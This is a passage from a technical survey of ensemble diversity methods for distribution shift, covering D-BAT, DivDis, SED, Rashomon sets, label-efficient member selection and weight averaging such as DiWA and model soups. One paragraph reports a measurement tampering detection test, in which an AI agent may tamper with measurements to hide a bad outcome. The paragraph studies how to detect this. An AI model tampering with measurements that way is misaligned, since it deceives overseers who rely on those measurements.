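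D-BAT's 60.2% is far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported on the same dataset. Much of the gap may come from tuning. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation data and chose a disagreement weight of 0.0001, while Daniels and colleagues tuned without labels from the shifted data and used 0.15. A very small weight can mask the fault in D-BAT's loss, but finding that weight requires labels from the shifted data.

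ACE needs a good lower bound instead. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic images, but they chose the cut-off for a noticeable increase in loss knowing the true mix rates. They also warn that members can meet the bound by disagreeing over irrelevant features.

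ACE was tested on language models in a task with a naturally low mix rate. In measurement tampering detection, a model learns to predict several measurements of whether an outcome is good, and an AI agent may tamper with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. All measurements are reliable in the trusted data, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always agree there. In the untrusted data they disagree in about 10% of cases. ACE came within 1% of the best specialised method on one of two datasets and fell short of it on the other, but beat DivDis on both. The specialised method also used cases where the measurements contradicted one another, which ACE did not.

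### Disagreeing without unlabelled data

For a dataset as varied as ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it is hard to say what suitable unlabelled data would be. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, did without them. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's penalty to the labelled training photographs and gives more weight to the hard ones. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on photograph $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in its batch, the weight is

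$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

Within a batch, photographs with a higher loss get more weight. The average weight in the batch is $1/\bar\ell$, so the pressure to disagree is weak early in training, when losses are high, and grows as the members improve. SED saves computation by comparing only one random pair of members per batch and training only the last two layers of a pre-trained network.

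This creates a conflict that D-BAT avoids, because a hard training photograph has a known label and two members that disagree about it can't both be right. The hope is that the ensemble's usual features fail on the photographs that are hard for it, and that other features would lead to a different answer. Rubinstein and colleagues offer no theory for when this holds.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the ensembles on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A single model classified 44.7% of these images correctly. Averaging the members' output scores raised accuracy to 48.7% with five SED members and 53.8% with fifty, while weight averaging reached 46.1% and 46.5%. SED showed no such advantage under oracle selection. With five members, the best single model came from a collection trained independently with different settings rather than from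 any method that forces members to disagree. Part of SED's gain may not come from the disagreement term, since training with random pairs sometimes produced diversity and better performance without it.

In the same experiments, D-BAT and DivDis hardly diversified the members. On mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, five members trained with either method gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for five independently trained members. Rubinstein and colleagues trained all the D-BAT members at once on a frozen network, a set-up that D-BAT's inventors advised against, so their result is not a fair test of the original method.

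SED could also produce far too much disagreement. The five-member ensemble that best distinguished corrupted photographs from normal ones gave an average of five different answers per image, even on normal photographs. It correctly classified 1% of the ImageNet validation set, compared with 85.4% for a single model.

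## When a diverse set contains a robust model, and how to find it

Diversity training helps someone who plans to select a single model only if it produces at least one robust model. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied when D-BAT and DivDis produce one, assuming that someone then picks the best model without error. They found that success depends on how the shortcut relates to the correct label in the unlabelled data and on which rules the network learns easily.

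### How often the shortcut is right on the unlabelled data

The spurious ratio is the share of inputs for which a shortcut gives the correct label. For a shortcut $h$, the correct rule $h^*$ and inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, it is

$$r = P_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]$$

In the bird task with perfect blue skies, the ratio is 1 on the training data. It is 0 on a set of only birds on lawns and aircraft in blue skies. If half the photographs are of this kind and half resemble the training data, the ratio is 0.5. For the blue rule and the outline rule, the ratio equals one minus the mix rate that Daniels and colleagues later used.

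Benoit and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show what each method learns at different ratios. Each input is a point in a square, with coordinates between −1 and 1. The correct label is 1 in the right half of the square and 0 in the left half, while the shortcut gives 1 in the bottom half and 0 in the top half. Labelled points come only from the top-left quadrant, where both rules give 0, and the bottom-right quadrant, where both give 1. In the other two quadrants, the rules give opposite labels. Each model has to separate the classes with a straight line through the centre, and the first model has already learned the shortcut.

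The example compares D-BAT with DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its members one after another. At a ratio of 0, the unlabelled points all lie in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. D-BAT's second model has to contradict the first on all of them. Only the correct rule and the reverse of the shortcut do this. The reversed shortcut gets every training label wrong, so D-BAT finds the correct rule. DivDis-Seq trains its second model to make predictions that are independent of the first model's, which here means agreeing with it on half of the unlabelled points. The line that does this runs diagonally through the same two quadrants. It fits the training data perfectly but misclassifies half of the points there.

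At a ratio of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover the whole square. The correct rule agrees with the shortcut on exactly half of them, so DivDis-Seq finds the correct rule. D-BAT still penalises every agreement, including those in the training quadrants, where the first model is right. If the weight on disagreement is large enough, D-BAT's second model is the reversed shortcut.

The next table gives the second model's accuracy over the whole square. Angles are measured from the horizontal, so the correct line is at 90°.

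| Spurious ratio | D-BAT's second model | Accuracy | DivDis-Seq's second model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Correct rule | 100% | Line at 45° | 75% |
| 0.25 | Reversed shortcut | 50% | Line at 56° | 83% |
| 0.5 | Reversed shortcut | 50% | Correct rule | 100% |

For DivDis-Seq, the angle is $90^\circ - \arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r}$, so the line turns steadily towards the correct one as the ratio rises. The proof that D-BAT's line changes suddenly assumes that all models are completely certain of their answers. But when Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's line turned gradually from the correct rule to the reversed shortcut.

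They then trained small networks on the vehicle task, in which a handwritten digit is the shortcut. D-BAT again did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other ratios. Tuning the weight on disagreement separately for each ratio did not make up for this drop. As the ratio approached 1 and the unlabelled images became more like the training images, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance.

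The effect was much smaller on a larger dataset of celebrity faces, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. D-BAT reached 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while DivDis-Seq reached 84.8% and 86.1%. Each method did best at the ratio the theory predicts, but by less than two points. The ratio may matter less on natural photographs than on the artificial images.

### Diverse models can all be wrong

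In the square, the pressure to disagree leads to the correct rule only because every model has to be a straight line through the centre. But a flexible enough neural network can fit the training data and still label $N$ new photographs in any of the $2^N$ ways possible with two classes.

Benoit and colleagues prove that many of these models can differ strongly from one another without any of them being useful. Suppose neither of two new photographs shows a bird, so the correct labels are 00, and three models label them 01, 10 and 11. The first two models agree on neither photograph, and each agrees with the third on one. Every pair therefore agrees on at most half of the photographs, which is the kind of disagreement that both D-BAT and DivDis are designed to produce. But the first two models are each right on only one photograph and the third is right on neither, so none does better than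 random guessing.

The example extends to four photographs. Each of the four possible labellings of two photographs produces two labellings of four, one by adding an exact copy and the other by adding a copy with 0s and 1s swapped. For example, 00 becomes 0000 and 0011, and 01 becomes 0101 and 0110. Any two of the eight resulting labellings agree on at most two photographs. If the correct labelling is 0000, removing it leaves seven models, of which six are right on half of the photographs and one is right on none. If the correct labels aren't all 0, swapping 0 and 1 in every model's answers on the photographs whose correct label is 1 gives the same result.

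Repeating the doubling gives $2N-1$ such models whenever $N$ is a power of two. For 1,024 photographs, there can be 2,047 models that are all diverse by this standard and all at or below chance. (Benoit and colleagues state the result for any number of photographs, but it doesn't hold for every number. With three photographs, at most three such models exist, not five.)

The proof shows only that useless diversity is possible. Neural networks learn some labellings more easily than others, so Benoit and colleagues checked what kind of rules D-BAT and DivDis find in training. They trained pairs of new networks on the labels a member had assigned and measured how often the two networks in each pair agreed on other images. Agreement is high when the labels follow a rule that such networks learn easily. On a two-class task with a planted shortcut, agreement was 0.83 for the correct labels and 0.63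 for random ones. It was 0.82 for the D-BAT member's labels and 0.81 for the DivDis member's, so both members had learned structured rules. But their accuracy was only 60% and 57%, where chance is 50%.

Pre-training changed which rules the members learned. On Waterbirds, D-BAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 25.3% with a network trained from scratch and 59.1% with the same network pre-trained on ImageNet. For DivDis, the figures were 28.9% and 81.3%. Agreement between pairs of new networks was high in all four cases, so it did not show which members were robust.

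Diversity training therefore needs an inductive bias that fits the task. It pushes the members to learn different rules, but the network's architecture and pre-training largely determine which ones. If the network doesn't easily learn to recognize birds by their outline, the members will probably rely on different properties of the background.

### Which network to start from

Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pre-training on Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds without exceptions in training. The table shows three of the ten. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last row is a ViT that was pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images instead of predicting ImageNet labels. Scores are average accuracy for Office-Home and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, both in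 percent.

| Pre-trained network | Office-Home, ordinary training | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT, hidden image parts | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |

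For each method and dataset, the best of the ten networks beat the second best by 10 to about 20 points. On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than diversity training. Replacing ResNet50 with the ViT in the second row raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 17.6 points, and D-BAT then added only 3.3. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is perfect, D-BAT more than doubled ResNet50's score.

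No network was best on both datasets. The ViT in the last row had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was well below the best network in all four comparisons, so ImageNet accuracy wasn't a reliable guide either. Builders may therefore have to try several networks, and they need labels from the shifted data or other side information to compare them.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, which they divided into two groups of five classes. They used two artificial labellings. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without convolutions, learns one more readily, and ResNet18, a small convolutional network, learns the other more readily. The training set contained only images where both labellings matched the correct label, so each network had its own perfect shortcut. Between runs, the researchers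 changed only the unlabelled images. In each run, they trained two members with D-BAT and tested them on new images from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio 0 for the MLP's shortcut, 0.5 for ResNet18's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Ratio 0.5 for the MLP's shortcut, 0 for ResNet18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when its shortcut was always wrong on the unlabelled images, which is the case where D-BAT works best. Each did little better than chance when its shortcut was right half the time. The researchers designed the data to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in practice. It does show that the same dataset can have a different spurious ratio for each shortcut. To choose a diversity loss that suits their unlabelled images, builders therefore need to know which shortcut their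 network will learn first.

### Why more members did not help

If neither of two members learns the correct rule, a member of a larger collection still might. Benoit and colleagues tested this by taking the second-best network for each method and dataset and training up to five members. The best member's score hardly changed. With D-BAT on Waterbirds it stayed at 57.1%, because each member after the second reached only about 45%. With DivDis on Office-Home it fell from 55.9% to 53.1%. DivDis did even worse with larger collections of up to 64 members. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that DivDis's loss averages over all pairs of members (2,016 pairs for 64 members), and training no longer reduces this average well.

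In the collage experiment by Teney and colleagues, by contrast, increasing the collection from 32 to 96 members raised the average score of the best members by 1.6 points. One difference is that the four blocks of a collage required at least four specialists, whereas the Waterbirds task has one shortcut and one intended feature, which two members can cover.

The two kinds of penalty also differ in how many members they can accommodate. With two classes, if two members disagree about a photograph, a third has to agree with one of them. D-BAT's loss can therefore never be close to zero for three members on such photographs, and it may push the third towards worse answers. The gradient penalty doesn't have this limit, because an image has thousands of pixels, so many members can have gradients with a dot product of zero. The two-class limit doesn't explain the result on Office-Home, which has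 65 classes. There, the second-best networks may have lacked features that more members could use.

### When an equally good model survives the shift

Diversity training finds a few models, but many more may fit the training data about as well. The set of all models whose loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest is called the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a set contains a model that works on altered data.

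They start from a simple inequality. Let $E(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on the altered data, and let $\hat f$ be the best model on the original data. Then

$$|E(f)-E(\hat f)| \le \text{share of altered inputs on which } f \text{ and } \hat f \text{ disagree}$$

If two bird classifiers differ on 5% of the shifted photographs, their error rates can't differ by more than five percentage points. A robust alternative to a failing model must therefore disagree with it often on the shifted data. But a model that often disagrees with the failing one isn't necessarily robust, as the three models with the labels 01, 10 and 11 illustrate.

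A second result concerns small covariate shifts and losses between 0 and 1. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new distributions is at most $\epsilon^2/8$, a model within $\epsilon/2$ of the best on the original data remains within $\epsilon$ of the best on the new data. Under this limit, the probability of any set of inputs changes by at most $\epsilon/4$, so any model's average loss also changes by at most $\epsilon/4$. In the worst case, the chosen model's loss rises by $\epsilon/4$ and the new best model's loss falls by $\epsilon/4$, so the gap widens by $\epsilon/2$.

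For $\epsilon=0.1$, this argument covers a shift that replaces up to 2.5% of the photographs. It guarantees only that the model stays close to the best available one, since all models may get worse. By the same reasoning, the original best model stays within 0.05 of the new best, so switching to another member gains little under a shift this small.

Hsu and colleagues also consider a change in the labels when the inputs stay the same. For linear regression with squared error, they prove that at least one model is within $\epsilon$ of the best both before and after the change if

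$$\text{TV} \le \frac{2\sqrt{\epsilon\,\sigma_{\min}}}{(b-a)\,C}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. All labels lie between $a$ and $b$, and $C$ is the greatest length of an input vector. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs, and it is small when some combination of features stays close to zero. In the simplified bird task with one number for blue and one for the outline, the two numbers are always equal in training, so their difference is always zero and $\sigma_{\min}=0$. The theorem then gives no guarantee for even a small change in the labels. It is most useful when the data already separate the features, which they don't when a shortcut is perfect.

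In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues used small decision trees, for which an algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set. Their six datasets included records of loans and repeat offences, and the Rashomon sets contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees. They altered the inputs slightly to make the best tree fail, then tested the others on the altered inputs. Trees that differed more from the best tree on normal data tended to do better. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

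This is good evidence that near-optimal models can fail on different inputs, but the test favours diversity because the alterations targeted one tree, which gave trees unlike it an advantage. A natural shift doesn't target a single model, and it can affect a shortcut that most of the near-optimal models share. On two of the datasets, some trees that gave the same answers as the best tree on normal data did well on the altered data. Models that give the same answers on familiar data may therefore still be worth keeping.

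### What strong disagreement indicates

If robust alternatives must disagree with a failing model, builders might treat disagreement among an ensemble's members as a warning. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, investigated how this disagreement depends on the strength of a shortcut. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In some versions of the training data, the colour of the whole image indicated the class in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. In others, a single coloured pixel indicated the class. The test images showed the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes.

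They measured disagreement by

$$H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the set of class probabilities from member $i$, $\bar q$ is the average over the $m$ members, and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If each of three members is certain of a different class, the result is $\ln 3$, the maximum. It is 0 if all three are certain of the same class, and also if all three give each class a probability of one third.

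Without a shortcut, disagreement varied widely between test images and rarely came close to the maximum. With a strong colour shortcut, disagreement was close to the maximum on most images, and the members gave their conflicting answers with almost complete confidence. The pattern was weaker when fewer training images had the shortcut and when the shortcut was a single pixel. When every training image had the pixel shortcut, the members' answers began to agree again later in training.

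Wimmer and colleagues suggest that shortcuts cause such conflicts because at most one of several conflicting rules can be correct. But the members may all have learned to use colour and given arbitrary answers on images without the training colours. The blue-sky classifiers might disagree in the same way about a gull at dusk, although none of them uses outlines. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no answer was correct for the digit 0.

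Strong, confident disagreement among members is therefore a reason to suspect shortcuts, but it doesn't show that any member is robust. Agreement doesn't show robustness either because, as Wimmer and colleagues point out, all members can learn the same shortcut.

### How many labels it takes to choose a member

In practice, builders don't have the perfect selection that Benoit and colleagues assume. The most direct substitute is to label some random photographs from the new setting and keep the member that gets the most right. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of labels this takes. With $n$ random labels, the probability that a member's measured accuracy is off by more than $\epsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. For $K$ members, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large. If none is, the member with the highest measured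 accuracy is within $\epsilon$ of the best. To keep the probability of failure below $d$, it is therefore enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{d}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=0.05$, this is about 880 labels for two members and 1,570 for 64, so 32 times as many members require less than twice as many labels. If a larger collection is more likely to contain a robust member, selecting from it takes only modestly more labels. Halving $\epsilon$, by contrast, takes four times as many.

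Most of these labels are wasted if the members usually agree, because labelling a photograph doesn't help builders choose between two members that give the same answer for it. Builders can instead label only photographs on which the members disagree, as in DivDis. With two classes, exactly one of the two members is right on each of these. If the outline member is right on every disagreement, one label is enough to identify it. If it is right on 90% of them, labelling three at random and choosing the member that is right more often will select it with 97% probability.

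The same kind of bound covers the general case. Suppose two members disagree on a share $s$ of the photographs, and the better one is ahead by at least $\epsilon$ in overall accuracy. Its lead among the disagreements alone is then at least $\epsilon/s$, and the number of labels needed is at most

$$n = \frac{2s^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{d}$$

For $s=0.2$, with the same $\epsilon$ and $d$ as before, 24 labels are enough. Someone labelling at random would need to label about 120 photographs to find 24 disagreements. The difference between 120 and 880 comes from a sharper calculation, which compares the two members directly instead of estimating the accuracy of each. If the members disagree on fewer than a tenth of the photographs, no labels are needed, because their accuracies can't differ by more than 0.1.

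This explains how DivDis can choose between two heads with only 16 labels. By the same bound, 16 random disagreements are enough if the better head is right on at least 81% of them. But DivDis picks the photographs on which the heads disagree most strongly, and these may not be typical of the rest. If they are unusually dark, for example, the head that does better on them might not be better overall.

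Larger collections can save even more labels. If one of 64 models is always right and each labelled photograph rules out half of the remaining models, six labels are enough to identify it. Real models make scattered mistakes, so a builder can't safely discard one after a single error and will need more than six labels.

Labelling only the photographs that members disagree on doesn't show whether the winning member is accurate. If one member labels two photographs 01, another labels them 10, and the correct labels are 00, each gets one right and they tie at chance. Two blue-sky members could also mislabel every photograph of a bird on a lawn in the same way, and the builder would label none of those photographs because the members agree on them. To check the chosen member, the builder has to label a fresh random sample from the new setting. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 labels are enough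 to estimate its accuracy to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

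## Averaging separately trained models on shifted benchmarks

Without labels from the new setting, a builder can't select a member this way but can still average all the members' predictions. However, an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 times as much computation per photograph as a single network. Weight averaging avoids the extra computation because it leaves only one network to run.

### Why averaging parameters can work

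Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. Suppose networks A and B each have two hidden units. In A, the first unit responds to outlines and raises the score for "bird" (output weight +1), and the second responds to streets and lowers it (output weight −1). B has the same two units in the opposite order, so both networks give identical outputs. In the averaged network, each unit responds half to outlines and half to streets, and its output weight is 0, so every photograph gets a score of 0.

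Builders avoid this by starting all members from the same pre-trained network. Its units already have their roles, and moderate fine-tuning probably leaves most of those roles in place. The property the members need is called linear mode connectivity. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, define it for two sets of parameters $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ by

$$\text{acc}\big((1-\lambda)\,\theta_a+\lambda\,\theta_b\big) \gtrsim (1-\lambda)\,\text{acc}(\theta_a)+\lambda\,\text{acc}(\theta_b) \quad \text{for all } \lambda \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

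where acc is accuracy on the test data. If one member is right on 60% of the photographs and the other on 70%, the network halfway between them has to be right on about 65% or more. An older definition was looser and allowed the error to rise by up to 2% above the worse member's.

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier evidence on when two networks' parameters can be averaged without losing accuracy. In one experiment, two networks were trained on ImageNet from the same random parameters, but with the examples in a different order, and averaging them produced a network no better than chance. When the two runs shared part of their training before they split, averaging no longer reduced accuracy. Averaging two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network produced one at least as accurate as either.

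Members still need to differ for the average to improve on them. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the directions two members had moved from their shared starting point. Pairs with a wider angle gained more from averaging. Changing the learning rate, the seed or the data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) widened the angle, but very high learning rates could push members so far apart that models partway between them were less accurate.

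The same researchers derived an approximation that shows when weight averaging should beat an ensemble of the same two models. For cross-entropy loss and an ensemble that averages logits, the difference is

$$L_{\text{weights}}-L_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_Y\big(\Delta f_Y(x)\big)\big]\right)$$

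Here $\alpha$ is the second model's share of the average, $\beta$ rescales the logits so that confidence matches accuracy, and $\Delta f_Y$ is the difference between the two models' logits for class $Y$. The variance is over classes, weighted by the averaged network's probabilities. The first term favours weight averaging if the loss is convex along the line between the models, as it is when both lie on the sides of the same valley. The second term always favours the ensemble. It grows as the models' outputs diverge, unless the averaged network is nearly certain of its answer.

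The approximation assumes that the logits change almost linearly along the line. It matched the measured differences well once Wortsman and colleagues excluded the highest learning rate, which had moved the members far from their starting point.

### The DiWA recipe

Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) is the method that Ramé and colleagues built on their four-term error formula. It tries to lower the covariance between members without breaking the average:

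1. Take a network pre-trained on ImageNet and attach a new classifier for the task. Preferably, train this classifier first with the rest of the network frozen, a step called linear probing. Every run starts from the result.
2. Fine-tune 20 copies separately. Each run draws its own learning rate, dropout and weight decay from short lists and sees the examples in its own order.
3. From each run, keep the parameters that had the highest accuracy on ID validation data.
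4. Average all 20 sets of parameters. Alternatively, rank them by validation accuracy and add each one only if the average's validation accuracy doesn't fall.

The hyperparameter lists are deliberately mild. The learning rates are 1, 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the usual search range for the benchmark reaches about 32 × 10⁻⁵. Ramé and colleagues tested averaging without these precautions on Office-Home, with 20 members and the "Art" images as the OOD test set.

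| Training runs | Weight average | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same initial classifier, mild settings | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different initial classifiers, mild settings | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Same initial classifier, extreme settings | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Giving the members different initial classifiers made them more diverse. The ensemble gained 1.4 points, but the weight average lost 2.3 because the members' parameters were no longer compatible. Extreme settings also increased diversity, but they produced some bad members, so even the ensemble got worse, and the weight average lost more than ten points.

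### Results on DomainBed

The main test was DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets. Each dataset has pictures of the same classes in several styles or from several places. Models train on all but one of these groups and are tested on the remaining one, which is the OOD test set, with each group held out in turn. The five datasets are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita (photographs of wild animals at different locations) and DomainNet (six styles, including paintings and sketches). According to Ye and colleagues, covariate shift dominates in all five, so averaging should help.

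The table gives OOD accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50, with linear probing before every run. The single model is the one with the best ID validation accuracy out of 20. "One run" averages the parameters from successive stages of a single training run.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
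| Weight average, one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, selected members | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

DiWA with 20 runs improved on the single model by 2.0 points on average. Averaging within one run gave 1.5 of those points, so the extra diversity of separate runs added about half a point. The gain was largest on DomainNet and PACS, and there was hardly any on VLCS. The single model's result on TerraIncognita varied by 1.8 points between data splits, more than DiWA's gain there.

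DiWA's lead over the ensemble also depended on linear probing. When the runs shared a random classifier instead, DiWA averaged 66.8% and the ensemble 67.1%. On TerraIncognita, DiWA fell to 48.9%, compared with 51.0% for the ensemble, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to a few bad runs. With linear probing and five runs, DiWA averaged 67.1%, so most of the benefit is available with less computing power.

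Members can also differ in their training objective. On the "Art" test, averaging 20 ordinary networks gave 67.3%. Ramé and colleagues also averaged networks trained with three different objectives: the ordinary one, one that blends images from different styles, and one that aligns the network's features across styles. This mixed collection reached 68.4%, while collections trained with only one of the latter two objectives reached 67.8% and 67.7%. The three kinds of network had parameters close enough to average, even though they had learned in different ways.

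### Does diversity explain the gain?

To link these gains to diversity, Ramé and colleagues counted the test images that exactly one of two members got wrong and divided by the number that both got wrong. With 20 images of the first kind and 10 of the second, the diversity is 2. They compared this number with the weight average's gain over its members' mean accuracy, for collections of two to nine members on Office-Home. More diverse collections gained more, and the same increase in diversity went with a larger increase in gain when collections had more members. The four-term formula predicts this stronger relationship because the factor $(M-1)/M$ in front of the covariance rises from 0.5 for two members to 0.89 for nine. They found the same pattern on PACS.

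As in the experiments by Wood and colleagues, this correlation alone is weak evidence for adding diversity, and the collections with extreme settings were more diverse but less accurate. A better test is to compare the final accuracy of two collections that start out equally accurate. Ramé and colleagues took 60 sets of parameters from separate runs and 60 from a single good run, ranked each group by validation accuracy, and averaged the best few in each. The two averages began at about the same accuracy, but the average across separate runs became the more accurate one as the researchers added more sets.

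The benefit disappeared on ColoredMNIST, where averaging barely changed accuracy on the reversed colours. When colour still mostly predicted the correct label, averaging all 20 networks lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 69.1%. Invariant risk minimization did better on the reversed colours only when the researchers chose its settings with labels from the test distribution, so this remedy also needed side information. With in-distribution validation data, its accuracy was 10.2%, no better than the other methods.

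### Model soups and the cost in ID accuracy

DomainBed scores measure only OOD accuracy, so they don't show whether averaging lowers accuracy on familiar data. Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, varying the learning rate, weight decay, length of training, data augmentation and label smoothing (a technique that discourages complete certainty), and called the averages of these models "soups". A uniform soup includes every model, while a greedy soup, like DiWA's second option, tries models in order of validation accuracy and keeps only those that don't lower the soup's validation accuracy. The OOD column is the average accuracy over five shifted versions of ImageNet.

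| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The uniform soup was 0.4 points less accurate than the best single model ID and 3.6 points more accurate OOD. The greedy soup, which used only five of the 72 models, beat the best single model on both. For both soups and ensembles, choosing members by ID accuracy raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The greedy ensemble had the highest ID accuracy of all the methods in the table and the lowest OOD accuracy of the four combinations. The two best single models differed by half a point on ImageNet but by four points OOD, an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

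Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer. The greedy soup, which averaged 14 of them, reached 90.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 85.0% on the shifted versions. The model with the best validation accuracy reached 90.7% and 84.4%. Choosing the single model with the highest average accuracy on the shifted data would have given 84.7% on that data. Averaging therefore did better than the best possible choice of one model, and it needed no labels from the shifted data.

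The OOD gain was 2.9 points for CLIP and 0.6 for ViT-G, but ViT-G had fewer errors to remove. The soup removed 5.6% of CLIP's OOD errors and 4.1% of ViT-G's. These models, like the ResNet-50 on DomainBed, date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures don't establish how much averaging would add to a current pre-trained model. The benefit was smaller for a network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet than for CLIP, whose training data were more varied.

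Soups lack the calibration benefit of ensembles. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of 20 networks that differed only in the random seed made confidence match accuracy better, but averaging their parameters did not. A builder who needs reliable probabilities may therefore still have to run every model in the ensemble.

### Diversity from other tasks

DiWA and soups limit diversity by starting every member from the same parameters. In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé and colleagues loosened this limit by first fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained network on different auxiliary tasks. They then fine-tuned each copy on the target task and averaged the resulting models. When the target was Office-Home, four of the 20 runs started directly from the ImageNet network, and for each of the other DomainBed datasets, four runs started from a copy fine-tuned on that dataset. All runs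 used the same initial classifier.

The average of all 20 networks reached 68.1% on DomainBed, compared with 67.6% without the auxiliary tasks. Most of the gain came from PACS (0.8 points) and Office-Home (1.0). Picking the single network with the best ID validation accuracy gave an average of 65.6% with or without the auxiliary tasks. Averaging the auxiliary networks before the final training, instead of after it, gave 65.8%, so it seems to matter that each network keeps what it learned from its auxiliary task until the end.

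Ratatouille's members were trained on four more labelled datasets, so some of the half-point difference may come from the extra data rather than diversity. Ramé and colleagues separated the two better in an experiment that varied the proportion of averaged networks that had first been trained on DomainNet. OOD accuracy on "Art" peaked when about half the networks had this extra training. The members' mean accuracy changes steadily with the proportion, so if it alone determined the result, the peak would be at one end. A peak in the middle suggests that the differences between the two groups helped.

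Linear mode connectivity held after the auxiliary training in most cases. Networks first trained on RxRx, a medical dataset unlike ImageNet, could still be useful in an average for Office-Home, but averaging failed for TerraIncognita and for the cancer images of Camelyon17. Ramé and colleagues conclude that either the auxiliary or the target task has to resemble the pre-training task.

They give no single figure for the loss in ID accuracy. Averaging also helped on ID data, but less, and the members were less diverse there. The best mixtures for ID and OOD data differed, so they describe a trade-off between diversity and ID accuracy. This trade-off appeared when they selected members by validation accuracy. On TerraIncognita, that selection kept only a few networks and reached 49.2% accuracy, while averaging all of them reached 51.8%.

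### When different inputs need different weights

All these methods give a member the same influence on every input. If one member is better by day and another at dusk, a builder with some labels from the new setting could give each more weight on the inputs it handles well. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, studied when this improves on one fixed set of weights. They used regression tasks and averaged predictions instead of parameters.

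Their measure of what there is to gain is

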